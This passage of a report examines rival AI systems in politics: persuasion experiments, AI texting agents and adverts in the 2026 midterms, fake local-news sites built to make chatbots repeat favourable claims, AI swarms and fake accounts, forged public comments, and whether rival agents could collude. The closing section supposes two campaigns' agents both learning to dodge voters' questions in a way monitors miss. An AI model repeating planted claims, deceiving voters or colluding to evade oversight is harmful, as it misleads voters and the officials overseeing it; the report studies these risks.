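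If the effects of AI conversations fade at the rate found in 2025, timing could matter a lot. Suppose each side's agent can move a voter by 10 points, and 40% of this remains after a month. If A's agent talks to the voter a month before the election and B's agent does so the day before, A's effect will have shrunk to 4 points, leaving a net shift of 6 points toward B. Both campaigns then have a reason to wait until the last few days, when their efforts would cancel out. This assumes that the two effects add up, which nobody has tested with rival chatbots.

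### When each side reaches different people

The effects of rival campaigns can also cancel out across an electorate, even if no voter hears both. In the American candidate study, a chatbot that agreed with the participant had little effect, so each campaign would gain most by talking to the other's supporters. If both did so equally well, the overall result might hardly change even though many people had shifted their views, and the two camps would end up closer together.

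Chen and colleagues' second experiment suggests that AI persuasion may not affect both sides equally. Averaged over the four models, chatbots moved about 21% of people who opposed a policy towards support, but only about 10% of supporters towards opposition. Support was the more Democratic position on both issues. If each side's agents talked to a thousand opponents, about 110 more people would move towards the Democratic position than away from it. But the two groups held different views from the start, and one may have been easier to persuade. The experiment also covered only two issues, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

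### Disclosure, disapproval and attacks by rivals

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a label reduces persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies, and varied only what the survey page told them:

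| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone probably failed because, even without it, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. The fuller disclosure quoted the position the chatbot would defend, its method and its instruction to hide its aim. It also made people more willing to penalise the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure worked, and its effect might weaken as people get used to it.

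A campaign that disclosed this much on its own would lose about half its influence, while a rival that disclosed nothing would lose none. Campaigns are therefore unlikely to disclose it voluntarily. A rule requiring disclosure would need audits, because a campaign could lie about its chatbot's instructions.

Public disapproval might restrain campaigns even without such a rule. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The scenarios varied in whether a person or an AI chatbot would contact them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. On seven-point scales, people rated AI contact nearly 0.6 points less acceptable than contact from a person, and judged the organisation behind it about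 half a point more harshly.

They were just as willing to take part, though, so this penalty would not necessarily stop AI from reaching them. People also said they were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future when the contact came from AI. If they did, one party's chatbots could make voters harder for every party to reach, and that party would suffer only part of the harm. The participants judged a description and might react differently to a real conversation.

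Rivals can also try to discredit each other's chatbots. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting misconceptions about economics when people believed it was politically biased. A campaign could accuse any chatbot of bias, even an honest one. Exposing an actual falsehood might be more effective. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who remained confident in the right answer while an AI argued for a wrong one followed its advice less afterwards. There was no reliable drop for human persuaders. Since people seldom spot a chatbot's false claims unaided, an opponent that points them out could make voters more sceptical of the chatbot's other claims.

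## AI systems at cross purposes in real elections and public consultations

Experiments show how much a conversation with an AI system can persuade people who have agreed to take part. In the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns used such systems on ordinary voters and against real opponents. In recent public consultations, however, it is often unclear whether AI wrote the messages.

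### AI agents that text voters

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that hold text conversations with voters for political campaigns, using approved material and instructions from the campaign. The agents record what voters care about and, in some campaigns, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, used such agents although he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres.

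By the end of October, the firm Vector Political had sent over 3 million messages and held over 35,000 conversations, about 12 per 1,000 messages. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at the firm says that 5% to 10% of people respond and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. In almost all campaigns, a person still writes the first message, and the AI takes over only when somebody replies.

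These numbers limit what the agents could have achieved. If one conversation in 50 changed a vote, Vector Political would have changed about 700 votes across all its clients' races. That rate is invented, but few Americans in the experiment with candidate chatbots changed how they planned to vote. Many people who answer a campaign's text probably already support the candidate, which would lower the number further.

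Both parties used the technology. KERA News reports that Republicans adopted it faster. The Hindustan Times reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company whose AI platform texts voters. The firms' counts don't include how often rival agents texted the same voter, so they can't show whether the agents' efforts cancelled out.

### Adverts made with AI

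The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted at least 220 campaign adverts with AI-generated content. One showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Campaigns and their allies spent more than $137 million airing the adverts, 88% of it on the Republican side. The Standard (2026) reports that spending in the 2024 election cycle was only $50,000, and that the project considers its new count almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect.

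The $137 million measures exposure and averages about $620,000 per advert. AI makes adverts cheaper to produce but doesn't reduce the price of a television slot, so it has less effect on the number of adverts voters see than on the number of texts or letters a campaign can send. People also made these adverts using AI tools, rather than agents making them alone.

Republicans and their allies spent about seven times as much on AI adverts as everyone else, but their influence was not necessarily seven times as great, because their opponents could answer with conventional adverts. In Texas, AI adverts attacked the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico. The state still turned Democratic, according to the Los Angeles Times' post-election column *California nixed a billionaire tax* (2026), though the adverts may have reduced the Democratic vote.

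### Competition over chatbots' answers

Campaigns try to influence what chatbots tell voters about candidates. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants and its foundation, about 38% of voters had received election information from an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched CampSight, a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and issues and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation published research on how models answer questions about candidates and which sources they cite most often. Its director told *The Atlantic*, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now."

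Some of the methods could help voters. Campaigns design their websites so that AI agents can read them easily, and they add information to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that leading chatbots gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms. If each campaign supplies accurate facts that favor its own candidate, the answers may improve, as the theory of competition in persuasion suggests.

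VisionHeight, a cybersecurity firm, found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites that posed as local newspapers and were designed to make chatbots repeat favourable coverage of certain congressional candidates. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visited, apparently so that AI developers would train models on the text.

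A campaign that plants false claims in a chatbot's training data has to wait until the developer next retrains the model. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat the claims much sooner. If it based an answer on five pages, and two rival campaigns each got two fake newspapers among them, neither candidate would gain an advantage, but only one page of real reporting would be left. The number of fake websites doesn't show how often chatbots used them or whether voters believed the answers.

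### Fake accounts and the forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, a more advanced kind of influence operation in which AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memory pursue shared goals while varying their wording. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Such agents could make a minority opinion look like a consensus, or test millions of versions of a message and keep the ones that work.

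The forecast harm depends on how platforms, the media and politicians respond. Schroeder and colleagues also describe a precedent, Russia's human-run operation on Twitter in 2016. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could remove some of the limits on such an operation, such as staff costs and the time staff take to try out new messages.

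UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report, describes a study of the midterms by Cyabra, a company that monitors social media. Cyabra analysed about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts between 31 August and 19 October. The posts concerned six races in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio. Cyabra classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated, and linked roughly one post in nine to inauthentic activity. One profile in the Kansas Senate race didn't exist before April but published nearly 11,000 posts, an average of about 50 or more a day.

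These accounts only partly match the forecast. Cyabra says that people ran some of the profiles. It also looks for signs typical of older botnets, such as identical talking points and simultaneous posts. A swarm that varied its wording and timing would be harder to find this way, so Cyabra's results can't rule out swarms.

The count also depends on how often Cyabra mistakes real users for fake ones. If its tools found every fake account but also flagged 5% of the real ones, about 7,800 of the 19,300 accounts it counted would belong to real people. Cyabra has a commercial interest in the subject, and it hasn't established who was behind the networks.

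Most of the fake posts seem to have reached few people. Real accounts received 99.8% of views on X, and there is no evidence that the networks changed any votes. If one in nine posts on X was fake, the same share as in the whole study, the average real post got about 60 times as many views as the average fake one. But exposure can be higher in particular places. In the race for governor of Georgia, fake accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the Republican Rick Jackson and the Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms.

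In four of the races, fake accounts attacked candidates of both parties. Even if the attacks had no net effect on votes, they misled people who read the replies to learn what their neighbours thought. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could repair this kind of damage. Platforms often reward outrage, and honest campaigners can't use deception or impersonation, so they have to work harder for the same attention. Schroeder and colleagues would allow defensive agents only with verified evidence of manipulation, independent oversight and clear labels, because mass replies could also crowd out human voices.

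### The South Coast air-quality vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and much of the Los Angeles area. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to reduce the use of gas appliances. The rules would have charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결* (2026) reports that the sales target for zero-emission appliances would have risen from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

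Before the board voted in June 2025, it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules, but this doesn't show that the gas company paid for the campaign.

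According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district's cybersecurity team then contacted about 175 of the supposed senders to check whether the emails were genuine. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so two opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. Insiders at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but the district would not comment. Board member Janet Nguyen said she objected to the cost for households. Klink said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, so members could have voted no for reasons other than the emails.

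It's also unproven that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick offers AI help with writing, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that nobody had used AI to write the campaign's letters. He said the company had contacted over half a million people in the region. One email for every 25 people contacted is a believable response rate for genuine outreach, and is lower than the rate Vector Political reports for its texts.

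The three denials are the best evidence of impersonation, although Clevinger suggested the people might have forgotten, but they don't show how common it was. Even if the five who replied had been a random sample, the true share of disowned emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People who discover a message they never sent may also be more likely to reply. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) nevertheless calls the whole campaign a flood of fake comments.

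A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area has clearer evidence of forgery. Regulators there were reconsidering a rule that would gradually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a company that uses AI, paid by an advocacy group, the Bay Area Council, sent at least 85 emails asking for further study of the costs. Ten residents whose names appeared on such emails said they had not sent them.

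The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. But newspapers had already reported the forged emails by 1 April, when that quarter began, so the payment doesn't show that Chevron financed them. Staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. In November, the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had campaigned to keep it, announced in *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) that the rule had survived.

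### Washington State's tax on high incomes

In February 2026, the Washington legislature considered a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million. Residents could sign in for or against the bill on an online form that did not appear to check their identity. More than 100,000 entries opposed it, the most for any bill in the state's history. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that Republicans cited the number as evidence that the tax was unpopular.

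Someone had signed in supporters of the bill as opponents, including Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored it, and the leaders of two unions that backed it. One of these leaders had supposedly registered at 4:32 a.m. Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 impersonations and found 37,824 duplicate entries across two hearings. According to The Stranger's *Uh Oh, Someone Might be Doing Fraud* (2026), some names appeared more than 100 times.

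Other counts were very different. FOX 13 Seattle's *Lawmakers flag nearly 2,000 duplicate records in millionaires tax public sign-ins* (2026) gives a much lower number from legislators. In the Washington House Democrats' statement *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), the chair of the House Finance Committee spoke of potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. A Republican on the committee shared her concern about abuse but said that over 100,000 different people had signed in.

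Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative*, an analysis of the data, found suspicious overnight activity on both sides. About 2,800 names opposing the tax appeared only at night, and 934 entries supporting it arrived between 1 and 5 a.m. on one night. After removing suspicious names, the analysis still counted roughly 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters. It couldn't check identities, so it would have missed a forger who used a new name each time and worked during the day.

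Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, writes that the campaign against the tax appears to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. The evidence that the tax's supporters made public doesn't establish this, because a simple program without AI can fill in a form repeatedly and would explain the rapid entries and repeated names at least as well as a language model would.

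The suspicion also had political effects. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus statement *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* called the claim about bots false and insulting, and the senators' followers posted "I'm not a bot." Schroeder and colleagues foresaw that people might use false accusations of this kind to discredit real users. Impersonation therefore harmed both sides in Washington, because it put false names on the list and gave people a reason to doubt the genuine opponents.

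The legislature passed the tax anyway, and the governor signed it in March. KNKX's *Latest results for the 3 initiatives on every Washington voter's ballot* (2026) reports that opponents then collected more than 500,000 signatures for a vote on repeal. In November, voters kept the tax by 58% to 42%, although the sign-ins had been about ten to one against it. Polls had already found 61% support in February, so the gap probably wasn't due to opinions changing in the eight months before the vote, even though the tax's supporters raised more money than its opponents. The sign-ins would have been a poor guide to public opinion even if all of them had been genuine, because people who feel strongly are more likely to sign in.

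### When software reads the comments

Agencies receive more messages when messages are easier to produce, as the theory of contests predicts, so they have started to use AI to read them. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the CDC, the American public health agency, uses generative AI to judge whether a comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to group comments by topic and detect their sentiment.

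A lobby's AI could write comments that an agency's AI then reads. The accounts of the South Coast and Washington cases don't describe AI doing both, but agencies and advocacy firms already use the necessary tools. Laboratory experiments show that hostile text can mislead the model that reads it.

Even without a hostile text, AI-written comments can defeat the simpler tools agencies used before. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, explains that those tools group comments by similar wording. If a lobby sends 1,000 copies of one letter, an official sees one letter and a count. If AI rewords each copy, the official may see 1,000 separate letters and have to look for a new argument in each. A language model might recognise the shared argument, unless the lobby also added an invented personal story to each letter.

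The law mainly requires federal agencies to consider the substance of comments rather than count them, and the number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion. A tool that reports only "70% opposed" might give officials a figure they can't properly use and leave out the one comment that contains a new fact. Agencies must also be able to give reasons for a decision, and it is often impossible to explain how an AI system reached its conclusion. Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules if an agency relied on AI.

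In the worst outcome the Brookings essay describes, agencies can't tell valid comments from malicious ones and discount them all, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. This would hurt honest citizens most, since a large lobby can still hire people to meet officials in person. The essay adds that federal law doesn't let agencies dismiss every comment.

### What identity checks would catch

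The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9643, a bill by Representative Higgins of Louisiana, would require federal agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, which are large organised batches with the same substance. They could publish one example from each batch and state how many similar comments they received.

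Under the bill, the White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. Within two years, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report on how common computer-generated comments are and whether they affect rules. The bill doesn't ban AI-written comments or change how much weight agencies may give to mass comments.

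A check for a human sender would stop some abuses and miss others:

| What happens | Proof that a human submitted the comment | Confirmation by the named person | Label for mass comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program fills in thousands of forms | Stops it, if the test works | Stops it, if the names are false | Marks the comments if they are alike |
| A person signs with somebody else's name | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
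| Real supporters send letters that AI wrote | Allows them | Allows them | Marks them if the agency sees the shared argument |

The second row is the problem people complained about in California and Washington. H.R. 9643 doesn't require confirmation by the named person, and it wouldn't apply to regional boards or state legislatures. The South Coast district is considering a system that would require human verification for every submission. In California, Senator Christopher Cabaldon proposed SB 1159, which would make clear that "member of the public" does not include AI systems. It would also let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments, though agencies would still have to identify them.

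Consultation websites can also limit how fast comments are submitted. Regulations.gov, the main website for federal consultations, uses a test to keep bots off its form. According to the Brookings essay, organisations could submit comments automatically, but only 500 an hour. At that rate, a batch of 20,000 comments would take 40 hours, which gives staff time to notice but doesn't stop a sender who is willing to wait.

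Stricter checks can also keep out the people they are supposed to protect. In the South Coast case, about 3% of people replied when contacted. An agency that counted only emails whose senders answered a later message would probably have thrown out many genuine ones. Asking for confirmation at the moment of submission should work better. Schroeder and colleagues note that many people have no identity documents, that thieves can take over verified accounts, and that whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. They suggest letting people prove who they are once and then post without showing their names.

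### Whether rival systems colluded

None of these cases shows AI systems colluding across political sides. The fake accounts Cyabra identified attacked both parties, but they could have belonged to separate operators or to one that wanted to spread distrust. The overnight entries on both sides in Washington aren't evidence of contact between the people or programs behind them. Investigators found coordination only among accounts or messages that served the same campaign or spread the same talking points.

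The cases don't rule out collusion either, because nobody was looking for it. If two campaigns' texting agents both learned to change the subject when voters asked about pensions, each campaign's records would show only an agent that kept to its approved topics. An investigator would need both sets of records to notice that both agents avoided the question. Cyabra's method, which can find accounts that post the same thing at the same time, would miss this shared omission.
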